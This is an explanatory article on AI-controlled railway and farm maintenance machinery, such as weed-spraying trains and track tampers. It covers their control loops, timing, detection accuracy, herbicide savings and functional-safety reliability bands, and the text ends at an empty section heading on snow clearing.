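# AI-controlled maintenance machinery on vehicles: how the control loops work and how their safety is assured

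## Maintenance machines that act on a learned model's output

Envu runs its Smart Weeding System on trains, trucks and quad bikes. *Revolutionizing Weed Control in Hard-to-Treat Areas Globally* (Envu, 2024) describes how the system works on a train travelling at up to 60 km/h. A camera photographs the track, and an onboard computer looks for plants in the images. When the computer finds one, it signals a single nozzle without anyone on the train deciding to spray. A valve opens briefly as the nozzle passes the plant, releasing herbicide onto the leaves.

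AI-controlled maintenance machinery is vehicle-mounted equipment that maintains infrastructure, with a working part that moves in response to a learned model's output. A learned model is software whose behaviour developers fitted to example data instead of writing out its rules. Weed control is the best-documented use on railways. Fraunhofer IPM, a German research institute, explains in *Vegetation monitoring* that roots growing into the ballast, the crushed stone under the sleepers, stop rainwater from draining, and the silted stone then cushions the shocks of passing trains less well. Germany alone has more than 60,000 km of track to keep clear. Envu reports in *Smart Weeding System Earns Fresh Attention for Supporting Safer Rail Travel* (2026) that its weeding system has worked on European railways since 2018 and now runs in the UK, Germany, Sweden, France and Japan. The system covered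 54,000 km of railway in 2025, and only half of that distance needed treatment.

### Reporting, recommending and actuating

A learned model can sit in a maintenance operation in three arrangements, which differ in what stands between its output and a moving machine.

In a reporting arrangement, the model flags a defect and people deal with it later. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, took part in a 12-month trial of a camera in the driver's cab of an ordinary passenger train on the East Coast Main Line. The camera was meant to detect hazards such as overhanging trees and leaves automatically, according to Rail Technology Magazine's *Latest AI hazard detection technology trialled by Network Rail*. Hitachi (2024), one of the partners, also lists subsiding embankments. Neither kind of error causes a machine to move in this arrangement, so reporting a tree that is not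 there (a false detection) wastes somebody's time, while failing to report a real one (a missed detection) leaves the tree where it was.

Network Rail has a related tool for its railhead treatment trains, which blast leaf residue off the rails with water. A box on each train sends data to an online platform, which shows staff any stretch that did not get the expected treatment. Staff then decide whether to send a train back. Despite its title, Network Rail's *Tackling leaves on the line with artificial intelligence* (2024) mostly describes data analysis.

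In a recommending arrangement, the model proposes an action and a person confirms it before the machine moves. The clearest railway example is the tamper, a vehicle that lifts the track and pushes vibrating steel tines into the ballast to pack it under the sleepers. The tamper manufacturer Plasser & Theurer sells an AI assistant that works out where the tools should go, mainly at turnouts, where the rails branch and there are many obstacles. Operating staff must confirm each suggested action before the system executes it, according to the company's *Intelligent track maintenance machines gaining ground*. They can also change the suggested settings first, according to the company's *Plasser TampingAssistant*.

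In an actuating arrangement, the model's output goes straight to the machine. This is the only arrangement that takes the person out of each decision. The spraying train is an example. Fraunhofer IPM reports that two or three specialists used to watch the track from the train and trigger the spray by hand. Someone may still ride along to watch the system and stop it, but that person no longer decides when to spray.

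The line between recommending and actuating is less clear than these descriptions suggest. In another article, *Step by step to an automated tamping process*, Plasser & Theurer writes that its assistant allows even complex turnout areas to be treated "fully automatically". That is consistent with the confirmation step if one confirmation releases a long series of movements, but not if the operator has to approve every placement of the tines. It is therefore worth asking how much machine movement a single confirmation covers in any product that its maker calls an assistant.

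### The parts of the control loop

A control loop is the cycle in which a machine repeatedly senses, decides and acts. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, lists sensors, a controller, actuators and the signals that pass between them. In the machines this section covers, a learned model sits between the sensor and the controller.

*Robotic System with AI for Real Time Weed Detection, Canopy Aware Spraying* (2025) describes a small farm sprayer from South Dakota State University. The division is easy to see in this machine because a separate, cheap component handles each job.

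- The sensor is a camera. It delivers a grid of brightness values and carries no information about what is a plant.
- The learned model is a compact image-recognition network called YOLO11n, with a sister version that traces the plant's outline. Both run on a small onboard computer. They turn the grid into a claim about the world: there is a plant here, and its canopy is this large.
- The controller, an Arduino board with relays, turns that claim into commands for particular nozzles.
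- The actuator turns the command into physical action. Here it is a solenoid valve, in which an electromagnet opens the nozzle.

The team tested the sprayer indoors on 15 potted hibiscus plants that stood in for weeds. The test showed that the parts work together, but it gives little evidence of how the sprayer would perform in a field or on a railway.

Keeping the model and the controller separate is useful even when both run on the same computer, because engineers can still write ordinary rules in the controller. The Ecopatch farm sprayer, which Vision Systems Design covers in *Precision Agriculture*, uses learned models to analyse the image and hard-coded rules to decide whether to spray. Those rules weigh costs and benefits, taking weed density into account. Envu programs no-spray areas, such as bodies of water, into its system in advance. In both cases, a detected weed is only one of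 the conditions for opening the valve. Both are still actuating systems, because no person stands between the model and the valve.

The remaining part of the loop is feedback. In engineering, a loop is closed when the machine measures the result of its action and uses it to correct the next one, as a thermostat does with room temperature. IEEE's *Control Systems* describes a continuous cycle that drives a process towards a desired state. The word "loop" can mislead when applied to a spraying train, because the train photographs the next stretch of track and opens or closes the next valve without measuring whether the last plant died.

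The Swiss Federal Railways have worked with the supplier Phoenix Contact on a train that kills weeds with boiling water. Its controller uses the time of detection, the speed of the train and the size of the plant to calculate which valves to open and when. The plants begin to wilt only a few days after the train has passed, and the supplier's account on PLCnext Community describes using other trains to check the result later. Envu's customers can see on a web platform how much product went through individual nozzles, but not whether the treatment worked. In both cases, the result is known too late to correct the valves during the same pass. A weed that the model missed therefore stays in the track until another pass, and herbicide sprayed in the wrong place stays there too.

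Tamping comes much closer to a closed loop. Plasser & Theurer developed its BallastMonitoring system with the Austrian and Swiss railways and Graz University of Technology. The system determines the condition of the ballast as the tines sink into the stone, and the machine adjusts its tamping parameters within the same operation. Another function adapts the squeezing force, since too much force breaks the stones. A third monitors whether the void under the sleeper has filled and warns the operator if it has not, so the operator closes the loop. The company calls the assistant that positions the tools AI and describes these force and ballast functions as sensor-based. On this machine, the AI-based judgement therefore seems to be largely separate from the measurement and correction.

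### Working functions and safety functions

A learned model can open a nozzle when a plant appears in a camera image, or stop a moving tool when a person comes near it. Engineers treat these two uses very differently, even though the hardware and the type of model could be identical.

The first camera serves a working function, meaning that it helps the machine do its job. If it fails to detect a plant, a weed survives. The second serves a safety function, which is meant to prevent or reduce harm. If it fails to detect a person, the tool keeps moving towards somebody who may be relying on it to stop. A rough test for a safety function is whether switching it off would make the machine dangerous rather than just useless.

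A working function can also do harm. The first camera might open a nozzle above a stream or beside a track worker. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI systems, adopts a definition of harm that includes injury to people and damage to property or the environment. Under that definition, a device that closes the nozzles near water looks much like a safety function, even though it protects no one on the railway. Railway Gazette reports that the British spraying trains have a similar device, a tracking system that shuts off the nozzles automatically based on location. The law has its own definitions for deciding whether a manufacturer must treat such a shut-off as a safety component.

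Separating the two kinds of function lets a builder use the learned model in one and keep it out of the other, so an ordinary protective device can guard a machine whose work depends on AI. Such devices, including light curtains and laser scanners that stop a machine when someone enters a marked zone, have existed for decades. Their product standard sorts them into types and matches each type to a required reliability, as the German accident insurers' association (DGUV) explains in *Relationship between the type of an ESPE and the SIL/PL* (2015).

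### Functional safety and its reliability bands

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that determines which safety functions a machine needs and how dependable they must be. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a tamper's tines. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a rare crushing injury and a frequent bruise can both require action. The safe state is the condition a machine must reach when something fails. In this state, a sprayer's valves are closed and a tamper's tools are raised and locked.

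ISO/IEC repeat an order of preference from the general standard, IEC 61508: first a design that avoids the hazard, then guards and protective devices, and finally information for the user. For example, a lower pump pressure or a lighter tool needs no sensor to make it safe. Safety functions come second, and deal with the risk that remains after such design choices.

Engineers sort the failures of a safety function by cause. A random hardware failure happens when a component wears out or breaks, such as a relay contact welding shut, a wire snapping or a chip failing. Engineers cannot predict when a particular component will fail, but with data on enough components they can estimate the failure rate. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the design, the manufacture or the instructions. For example, a programmer might enter a stopping distance in feet when the sensor reports metres. Every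 machine with that software has the fault, it appears whenever the same conditions recur, and fitting a second identical unit does not help. Only a change to the design or the procedure removes it. When safety functions were all hardware, engineers worried mostly about random failures, but they shifted their attention to systematic ones as software took over those functions.

Standards express the required reliability of a safety function as an integrity level. IEC 61508 uses four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, and the machinery standard ISO 13849-1 uses five performance levels, PL a to PL e. For functions in frequent or continuous use, both scales set bands for the average rate of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the safety function unable to do its job. The PL bands below come from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*, and the SIL bands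 come from IEC 61508.

| Dangerous failures per hour | PL | SIL | Upper limit, as one failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | a | none | 10,000 hours |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 | 100,000 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 | about 330,000 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 | 1 million hours |
| 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 | 10 million hours |
| 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | none | 4 | 100 million hours |

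At the upper limit of PL d, a safety function fails dangerously about once in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running. A fleet of a hundred machines that each work 2,000 hours a year accumulates 200,000 hours annually, so its owner can expect one such failure every five years. A failure leads to injury only if somebody needs the safety function at that moment.

The band applies to the whole chain from sensor to actuator, so engineers add up the dangerous failure rates of the parts, as Schneider Electric describes. For example, a scanner with 1 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, a logic unit with 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ and a valve with 4 × 10⁻⁷ (invented figures) add up to 5.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is inside the band for PL d. A cheaper valve with a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ would raise the total into the band for PL b, however good the scanner is.

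According to Pepperl+Fuchs, when a safety function has to act no more than once a year, its SIL is based on failures per demand rather than per hour, from at most one failure in 10 demands for SIL 1 to at most one in 10,000 for SIL 4. A device that protects people working beside a machine may have to act many times in a shift, so the hourly bands apply here.

*Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025), a German guide to the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1, calculates the frequency of failure in one part of the assessment and covers systematic failures in another, under qualitative requirements. A low hourly failure rate is therefore not enough to achieve a performance level. The developer also has to show that the function was specified, designed and checked well enough to keep mistakes out.

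### Why a learned model fits the scheme badly

That second part of the assessment depends heavily on a specification of what the function must do. One person writes it, another checks the design against it, and testers check the product. Fraunhofer IPM's plant detector, which involves no learning as the institute describes it, suits this process well. Green vegetation reflects near-infrared and green light and absorbs most blue and red, so the system measures that pattern and triggers the nozzles when the signal reaches a threshold. An engineer can state this rule in a sentence and test values on either side of the threshold.

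Nobody can write a rule that defines "a person near the tool" in terms of pixels, so developers train a model on examples, which stand in for the missing part of the specification. ISO/IEC call such functions "less specification-driven" and warn that a model will be wrong where its training data omit important cases. More data does not automatically fix this, because common situations can outweigh rare, critical ones. A reviewer can confirm that the software runs the model correctly and still not know how the model will respond to a worker kneeling in wet orange clothing against a low sun.

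The model can miss that worker even when the lens is clean, the computer is working and the program is running as its developers intended. The hourly rates in the table do not count this error, because it is not a random hardware failure. It looks more like a systematic failure, since the same image will normally produce the same miss in every machine with that model, and only changing the model or the design will remove it. But the usual defences against systematic failures are designed to find people's mistakes, and here there may be no faulty line of code or wrong drawing to find.

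If people come within reach of a tool ten times an hour and the model misses one approach in a thousand, which would be a respectable score for image recognition, it misses one every 100 hours. That is 10⁻² per hour, a hundred times the upper limit of the weakest band, PL a. To stay below the limit of PL d, the model could miss no more than one approach in ten million. Neither standard prescribes this calculation, which is only a comparison of scale. A real system also takes many pictures of each approach, but this helps less than it might appear to, because whatever made the person hard to recognise in one picture is often still there in the next.

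## Weed-spraying trains: from camera image to open nozzle

On a spraying train, the cameras sit well ahead of the nozzles, so the control loop has a few seconds to respond after a camera passes a plant and before the nozzle reaches it. The best-documented examples are two trains that the contractor Certis runs and that Fraunhofer IPM fitted with cameras in early 2020. The institute's engineers describe them in the German railway journal EI (2020). These trains detect plants without a learned model, so they provide a baseline for judging what one adds.

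### Lighting and image capture

Each end of a Certis train carries eight cameras, so the train can spray while travelling in either direction. The cameras work in pairs, one taking a colour image and the other a near-infrared image of the same ground. Two pairs cover the sides of the track and two cover the middle. Each pixel covers about 1.5 mm of ballast.

Detail this fine is hard to capture from a moving train. At 50 km/h the train moves 13.9 mm in a millisecond, so a one-millisecond exposure would smear the edge of a leaf across nine pixels. Keeping the blur within one pixel requires an exposure of about a tenth of a millisecond, and very little light reaches the sensor in that time. The Certis trains compensate with panels of 500 high-power LEDs, which light the track evenly with white and infrared light. The lamps also let the trains work at night, when fewer other trains are running.

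Sunlight is harder to manage because it changes with the weather and casts shadows. *Optical sprayers* (2021), from Australia's grains research body GRDC, reports that shading was a large problem for forward-angled cameras on farm sprayers and that early models worked only in daylight. *Automated visual vegetation detection for weed management on transportation infrastructure* (Werner, Frey and Reiterer, 2023) describes how the Fraunhofer system deals with changing light. The system uses its own lamps, and it records dark frames so that it can remove the ambient light from the picture. It also merges neighbouring pixels to handle a wider range of brightness, which may be why the team puts the effective resolution at about 5 mm, coarser than the pixel size.

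### Detecting green with a threshold

The Certis system's software divides the track into strips parallel to the rails, and each strip into one-metre lengths, to form a grid of rectangles. The grid is 6.40 m wide on single track. On double track, it extends 3.20 m outwards but only 2 m towards the other track, so that the train does not spray the middle twice when it returns on that track. From the images, the software calculates the percentage of each rectangle's surface that reflects light as living plants do. If the percentage exceeds a threshold (10% in EI's example), the system issues a command to spray that rectangle.

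The operator can change the threshold, which determines which plants survive. Assuming the eight nozzles share the 6.40 m equally (users can adjust the strips), each rectangle measures 0.8 m², and plants must cover 0.08 m² of it, equivalent to a patch about 28 cm square, before a nozzle opens. The system is therefore designed to leave a lone seedling unsprayed. With a lower threshold, the train would spray the seedling, but also many more rectangles that contain hardly any growth.

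To check this rule on the track, engineers can put plants of known size on the ballast, drive over them and compare the measured coverage with the true figure. They can learn a good deal about other species from a test with one, because all of them contain chlorophyll. Dead stalks contain none, and Werner (2022) reports in *Erfassung von Grünflächen im Schienenbereich zur gezielten Reduktion von Pflanzenschutzmitteln* that the system filters out dead plant remains.

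### Detecting weeds with a learned model

The threshold does not distinguish a thistle from a dandelion. In its patent *Weeding systems and methods, railway weeding vehicles* (2018), the French company Bilberry proposes a learned model to identify the species. The train would carry at least two tanks with different products, each with its own valve, and the controller would choose the product according to the species.

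Bilberry's model is a convolutional network, a common type of image-recognition software. It takes a small block of pixels, multiplies each brightness value by the matching number in a grid called a kernel, and adds up the results. For example, a kernel with three rows and three columns might have −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. Over plain grey stone, the sum is zero. Where the left column of pixels has a brightness of 20 and the right column 90, the sum is 3 × (90 − 20) = 210, so this kernel detects vertical edges. The network applies many kernels, sets negative results to zero, keeps the highest value in each neighbourhood and repeats these steps on the result. It outputs a probability for each listed species and, in some versions, a box showing where the plant is in the image.

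For training, a rail vehicle with a camera collects hundreds or thousands of images of each species, people label the plants, and a training program determines the kernels from the labelled images. Nobody has to specify which features distinguish one species from another, which Bilberry presents as an advantage. However, this makes the model harder to inspect, because the only way to check it is to test it on a sample of the conditions it will meet. The patent lists 12 example species. Covering each at three growth stages, by day and night, and on wet and dry ballast would already require 144 combinations.

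The labels are another weak point, since people struggle to recognise plants in dark images. Bilberry's later patent, *System and method for railway weeding* (2025), pairs a daytime and a night-time photograph of the same scene. A person labels the daytime image, the software copies the label to the night-time image, and the model trains on that. In the simplest version, the camera stays in place between the two photographs. A working train at 50 km/h would move between 7 and 69 mm during the night-time exposures of 0.5 to 5 milliseconds that Bilberry gives. Unless the developers add blur to the training images, the model will learn from sharper images than it later receives.

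Bilberry's 2018 patent mentions an accuracy above 75%, and in particular above 90%. It defines accuracy as correctly detected weeds divided by weeds present. False detections do not lower this figure, so a system that reported every weed on its list in every image would score 100%. A patent sets out what its owner wants to protect, and this one includes no test report to support the percentages.

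Whether a railway needs species recognition depends mostly on the herbicide. Farmers distinguish between "green-on-brown" spraying, where any plant on bare soil is a target, and "green-on-green" spraying, where the machine must tell a weed from a crop. Spraying ballast is close to green-on-brown. If the train carries glyphosate, which kills most plants, knowing the species helps little. A learned model is more useful with more selective products such as sulfonylureas, which Envu's *Smart Weeding System (SWS) on Quad* lists among the alternatives, or when the railway wants to target one invasive plant. But species recognition also adds a new kind of error, in which the system detects the plant and opens the right nozzle on time but selects a product that does not kill it.

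It is not always clear which method a commercial vehicle uses. Geismar states that its weed-spraying truck, which runs on roads and rails, recognises plants with deep learning, which uses a network with many layers. Envu's accounts differ from each other. For its British trains, Envu describes cameras that distinguish plants by their chlorophyll, with a level that operators can adjust to target only large plants. It mentions using different products for different plant types only as a future possibility. Yet Envu's *Smart Weeding System Helps Vegetation Managers Target Invasive Plant Species in Europe* claims that an AI algorithm already identifies invasive species and applies the right herbicide. The vehicles may carry different versions of the system, so a railway should ask which one it is getting before relying on results from another country.

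### Timing the valve

Once the system has found a plant, the plant's position across the track determines which nozzle should open, and its position along the track determines when. Envu's quad has 12 individually controlled nozzles on a 5 m boom, or one for every 42 cm.

Let *d* be the distance between the ground in the image and the nozzle, *v* the speed of the train and *t*<sub>valve</sub> the delay between the command and the herbicide reaching the ground. The train keeps moving during that delay, so the controller must send the command early:

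- distance travelled since the image when the command is due = *d* − *v* × *t*<sub>valve</sub>
- time available for processing = *d*/*v* − *t*<sub>valve</sub>

If a train travels at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and *d* is 20 m, the nozzle reaches the plant 1.44 seconds after the photograph. According to Bilberry's 2018 patent, the spraying unit has a delay of around one second, including the time the valves and the liquid in the pipes take to move. That leaves about 0.44 seconds for processing, so the command must be sent when the train has travelled about 6.1 m.

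Real vehicles vary widely. The distances below come from EI for the Certis trains, Bilberry's patent for a road-rail vehicle, and PLCnext Community for the Swiss hot-water train.

| Vehicle | Camera to nozzle | Speed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certis train | 30 to 50 m | 50 km/h | 2.2 to 3.6 s |
| Worked example (assumed distance) | 20 m | 50 km/h | 1.44 s |
| Road-rail vehicle, upper end of the patent's range | 10 m | 30 km/h | 1.2 s |
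| Swiss hot-water train | at least 3.5 m | 40 km/h | 0.32 s |

On the Certis trains, Fraunhofer's engineers had to turn an image into a spray command within one second. At 30 m, this leaves about 1.2 seconds for the valves and pipes, which fits Bilberry's estimate. Fraunhofer IPM's *Weed Detection System* (2021) gives a processing time of less than a tenth of a second. The system achieves this with a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers configure for one task. On the Swiss train, detection and valve control take about two milliseconds, so nearly all of the 0.32 seconds is available for opening the valve.

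Processing also has to keep pace with the camera. In Bilberry's example, each image covers about 1 m of track, so a train at 60 km/h needs a new image every 60 milliseconds. If the computer takes longer over each one, images pile up, however far back the nozzles are. (A computer that works on several images in parallel can take longer over each, provided that it finishes one every 60 milliseconds.)

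Learned models can add a further complication because their processing time may vary. Stachniss and Pradalier, who helped to develop a weeding robot, note that most earlier machines needed fast detection that always took the same time, which ruled out slower methods such as learned models. Their robot accommodates varying delays by using several cameras with separate views. On a train, the controller can record where the camera took each image, so a variable delay does no harm as long as the slowest result arrives before the command is due. The controller should discard any result that arrives too late, since a late command would spray the wrong patch of ballast.

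The controller can wait for a set time or a set distance. If it waits for the 1.44 seconds in the example but the train slows and averages 47 km/h, the train covers only 18.8 m and the herbicide lands 1.2 m short of the plant. Werner reports that the Fraunhofer system avoids this by triggering both the cameras and the nozzles by distance travelled. Speed then matters only for the valve delay, which is still measured in time.

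Errors in measuring distance also misplace the spray. If a sensor counts wheel turns and the wheel has worn 2% smaller than the software assumes, the herbicide lands 0.4 m off over 20 m and 1 m off over 50 m. Placing the nozzles further back therefore gives the computer more time but increases this error. An unexpected valve delay of 50 milliseconds shifts the spray by 0.69 m at 50 km/h, whatever the distance. The supplier of the Swiss train warns that an error of just one to ten milliseconds would make the spray miss the plant. At 40 km/h, such errors shift the spray by about 1 to 11 cm, so a one-millisecond error can matter only for a very narrow jet or a tiny plant.

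The size of the target determines how much such errors matter. On the Certis trains, a nozzle treats a rectangle 1 m long, which passes beneath it in 72 milliseconds. A shift of 0.69 m leaves most of that rectangle unsprayed. The controller could compensate by opening the valve early and closing it late. But to cover an error of 0.69 m in either direction, it would have to spray 2.38 m to treat 1 m, and the extra spraying would use up much of the herbicide saved by good detection.

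### Spraying and recording

A simple pump and pipe may deliver liquid too fast or too slowly when a valve opens, because the number of open nozzles keeps changing. Iowa State University Extension's *Precision Spraying Technology* (2024) recommends circulating the liquid continuously through the boom, the bar that carries the nozzles, to keep coverage consistent.

The Swiss train's tank capacity limits how many false detections the operator can tolerate. The tanks hold 130,000 litres. With every valve open, the train would spray about 87 litres per metre and empty them after about 1.5 km.

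The last step is to record the results. The Fraunhofer system stores plant coverage with satellite positions, so a railway can follow the growth on its tracks over several years. Envu's British trains send weed density and herbicide use to a database, along with, according to Envu's newer description, the places where the system avoided treatment. Such records are good evidence of where the valves opened but much weaker evidence that the system found the weeds, because a plant that the model missed appears in the data as clean ballast.

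### The laboratory sprayer

The accounts of the trains give speeds, resolutions and savings, but not the share of plants that the spray hit. More detailed measurements come from the small South Dakota farm sprayer described earlier.

*Robotic System with AI for Real Time Weed Detection, Canopy Aware Spraying* describes a detector developed with 443 images, 18 of which were held back for the final test. The detector found 26 of the 27 plants in those 18 images and reported three plants that were not there. Its recall, the share of real plants found, was 26/27, or 96%. Its precision, the share of reports that were correct, was 26/29, or 90%. The abstract gives higher figures, a precision of 99% and a recall near 100%, which match the levels the model reached during training.

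With only 27 plants, even the lower figures are uncertain. If each plant were an independent trial, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to just under 100%. The trials were not independent, however, because the images showed the same 15 potted plants from different angles and in different light. The team also used those 15 plants for the spraying test, so the results show only that the sprayer can recognise plants it has already seen.

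The outline-tracing model, which lets the controller give larger plants more spray, did much worse, with a precision of 55% and a recall of 52%. The team measured spray coverage with strips of yellow paper that turn blue where droplets land, using five strips for each plant size. Average coverage was 16.2% for small plants, 21.5% for medium ones and 21.7% for large ones. Small plants received less spray, but medium and large plants received almost the same amount, even though the controller had a separate setting for each. The abstract also reports an overall average of 24.2%, which cannot be correct because it is higher than all three averages. The paper gives the same figure as the coverage of a single strip.

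Detection to actuation took less than 250 milliseconds. A train at 50 km/h travels about 3.5 m in that time, so this delay would not prevent the use of such inexpensive hardware on a railway, but the outline model would need far more work.

### Field trials and herbicide savings

Farm sprayers have gone through larger trials. The most widely studied is John Deere's See & Spray, which uses cameras along the boom and a learned model to find weeds. Lovett (2025), in *Precision agriculture research measures effectiveness of See & Spray technology*, reports that the machine reduced herbicide use by 43 to 59% in a three-year trial in Arkansas soybean fields. But at a low sensitivity setting, the number of weed seeds in the soil rose by 280% a year, which, taken at face value, means 3.8 times as many seeds after the first year.

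The two results should be read together, because a sprayer saves herbicide both where there are no weeds and where it misses them. If 30 of a field's 100 plots contain weeds, a perfect sprayer treats those 30 and saves 70% of the herbicide. A sprayer that misses a third of the weedy plots treats only 20 and saves 80%, though the extra saving may not last once the surviving weeds set seed.

Trials in Pennsylvania involved the same trade-off. John Wallace, who took part in them, told the Soybean Research & Information Network that his team had used the lowest sensitivity setting, and that the farmer was therefore accepting some surviving weeds in order to use less herbicide. Data from 75 fields also showed greater savings in larger fields, so a result from one farm is a poor guide to another. See & Spray operators can also choose a small, medium or large buffer around each weed, which changes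 how many nozzles open and for how long.

Universities ran these trials, but university trials are not always independent of the manufacturer. *Comparing herbicide application methods with See & Spray™ technology in soybean* (Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues, 2024) compares targeted with conventional spraying over two years in Arkansas and Mississippi. One of its authors works for Blue River Technology, the John Deere subsidiary that developed the machine. *Targeted weed management with precision sprayers in corn and soybean* (Leise, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of John Deere and Greeneye Technology sprayers in Nebraska. It notes that few field studies had compared weed control between commercial precision sprayers and conventional ones.

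The makers' own figures are similar to the Arkansas result. John Deere's *See & Spray™ Customers See 59% Average Herbicide Savings in 2024* (2024) covers more than a million acres of corn, soybean and cotton. For the following year, John Deere (2025) reports a reduction of nearly 50% over five million acres. The later figure counts only non-residual herbicide, which kills plants already growing. Many farmers also spread a residual herbicide over the whole field to stop seeds from sprouting, and a camera cannot reduce that cost. WSSA's *Smart Sprayer Study Confirms AI's Cost-Cutting Capabilities* (2026) therefore recommends sprayers with two tanks and two booms, which can apply both types in one pass.

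The main savings figure for weed-spraying trains comes from a manufacturer, Envu, which claims that its system can reduce herbicide use within the track area by up to 70%. The saving depends on how the railway sprayed before. Envu says that Britain's older trains sprayed either everything or nothing, so there was a lot of herbicide to save. In Germany, the cameras replaced crews who already sprayed only where they saw green, so the same train would probably save less there.

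## Track tampers, railhead cleaners, snowploughs and road-repair robots

A spraying train only applies liquid to the track, but other maintenance vehicles push steel tools into the ballast, throw snow over a guardrail or pour sealant into a crack, so a wrong command can cause immediate damage. Few of them let a learned model command the tool directly. The tampers in everyday service wait for an operator's confirmation, Japan's automated snowploughs follow a map, and British railhead cameras send pictures to staff. One road-repair robot is controlled much like the spraying train, but it is a prototype that has sealed only a few cracks.

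### Tamping machines

A tamper repeats the same cycle along the track. It positions its tamping unit over a sleeper, lifts the track and shifts it sideways into the target position, then lowers the tines to 15 to 20 mm below the underside of the sleeper. The tines squeeze ballast into the gap under the sleeper and withdraw. According to Plasser & Theurer's *Tamping technology in detail*, they vibrate at 35 Hz with an amplitude of 4 to 5 mm, and each squeeze lasts 0.8 to 1.2 seconds. If the vibration is sinusoidal and the amplitude is measured from the midpoint, the tip of a tine accelerates at up to (2π × 35)² × 0.005 ≈ 240 m/s², about 25 times gravity. The company warns that poor positioning can damage both sleepers and tines, and a cable or a point machine (the motor that moves the rails at a turnout) would probably be damaged more badly.

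The Plasser TampingAssistant is designed to keep the tines away from such things. A laser scanner, a colour camera and rail profile sensors at the front cabin scan the turnout ahead. Peter Wimmer, one of the developers, said in an interview with Plasser & Theurer that hand-written algorithms soon reached their limits, so the team trained a neural network on examples until it could classify objects that were similar but not identical. Once the network has identified the objects, a single set of rules for all turnout types determines where the tools go and which segments of the tamping unit to block.

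Wimmer also said that the team wanted more sensors, to recognise sleepers and obstacles hidden under ballast. More training would not enable the system to detect a cable that does not appear in the scan. He was speaking after the first delivery to a customer, in December 2018, and the company may have dealt with the problem since.

According to Plasser & Theurer, the assistant shows its recommendation on a screen, in green if its own check found nothing wrong and in red if there may be an irregularity, and carries it out once the operator presses a pedal. Manual control remains available as a back-up.

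The pedal suggests that the operator confirms each tamping cycle, not a whole turnout at once. It is less clear whether the machine moves any equipment before that confirmation. In Plasser & Theurer's list of steps, the system positions the working units first. If the machine follows that order, heavy equipment moves into place over the track before the operator confirms anything, and anyone standing beside the machine needs to know whether that happens.

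The system also records its recommendations and the operators' actions. A railway could count from these logs how often operators changed a suggestion, and at which kinds of obstacle. These counts would be better evidence about the model than a demonstration, although a low count could also mean that operators accept suggestions without checking them.

At the iaf trade fair in 2017, a tamper treated a turnout automatically while one operator supervised. At the same fair in May 2025, another machine did so with its operating desks empty and the driver there only to monitor (also covered in Railway Gazette's *Autonomous tamping machine demonstration*). Simon Misar of Plasser & Theurer writes in *Autonomous Tamping* that further steps are needed before such operation becomes part of everyday work. He reports that the confirmation-based assistant is on more than 10 machines in seven countries.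 In *We believe in railways*, its preview of a September 2026 trade fair, the company still calls the fully autonomous machine a "vision".

The same preview reports that TampingControl, the sensor-based system that adjusts the tamping parameters, runs on over 30 machines. It seems to be more widely used than the AI-based assistant. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the manufacturer, which does not say what share of obstacles the model misses.

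Plasser & Theurer's *Five steps to achieving fully autonomous track maintenance machines* describes the levels of automation the company aims to move through. At level 2, assistance systems help with parts of the work, but staff remain in control. At level 3, the machine carries out individual tasks such as tamping or lifting by itself, and staff intervene if something goes wrong. At level 4 they intervene only in exceptional cases, and at level 5 they monitor the machine remotely. An assistance system that needs the operator's confirmation before acting falls somewhere between levels 2 and 3. Moving fully to level 3 is a big change because the machine then lowers its tines into the ballast without waiting for the operator's agreement and keeps working unless the operator intervenes.

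### Railhead treatment

Crushed leaves make rails slippery. Every autumn, Network Rail runs 67 treatment trains, which spray 200 million litres of high-pressure water and apply sandite, a gritty paste that improves grip. A control loop might be able to use camera images to choose where these trains treat the rails.

In Britain, cameras currently help people make that decision. Rail Engineer's *Adhere & V/TSIC* describes a project that followed the October 2021 collision between two passenger trains at Salisbury, which was caused mainly by poor grip. Staff had been checking the rails by eye, often from behind a fence because they could not go onto the track without closing the line to trains. They made about 1,400 such inspections on the Wessex route alone in 2024.

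The supplier One Big Circle put cameras and lights on two passenger trains and one treatment vehicle. The cameras can take detailed pictures of the rail at 90 mph and send them to an online platform, where staff review them and decide what to do. The system can limit recording to places already known to be high-risk and add alerts where a train's wheels have slipped. The Wessex route has since equipped two more treatment vehicles and collected over 80,000 miles of data. The camera system is in regular use for reporting, but it does not close the control loop.

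One treatment vehicle has cameras at the front and rear to compare the rail before and after treatment. Rail Engineer suggests that this comparison might eventually allow a vehicle to vary the treatment or apply it only where the rail needs it. A weed-spraying train can't check its results in the same pass, because weeds take days to wilt.

To do that automatically, the controller would have to know how slippery the rail is, but a photograph shows dirt rather than friction. In a doctoral thesis, Folorunso developed a neural network for low adhesion using railhead images and friction measurements from British heritage railways, but this is research and does not control a treatment vehicle. The underlying science also has gaps. Britain's rail regulator, ORR (2025), is following up the Salisbury investigation's recommendation that Network Rail study how different kinds of contamination relate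 to low grip, to understand how well its treatment works.

A missed detection would also have worse consequences here than on a spraying train. If the model classifies a leaf-covered rail as clean and the controller switches off the water, the next train may not stop where its driver expects. A railway would therefore need much stronger evidence to justify saving water this way than to justify saving herbicide.

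New York has turned to lasers instead of water. The region's transport authority asked its board to approve a two-year, $14.8 million lease of three laser cleaning modules (MTA, 2025). According to the maker's description in Railway-News' *Keeping trains on track*, the laser switches off below 2 mph to avoid continuously heating one spot, and the system raises the laser clear of the rail for transport. These are fixed conditions that an engineer can write down, and the maker does not mention a learned model.

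### Snow clearing

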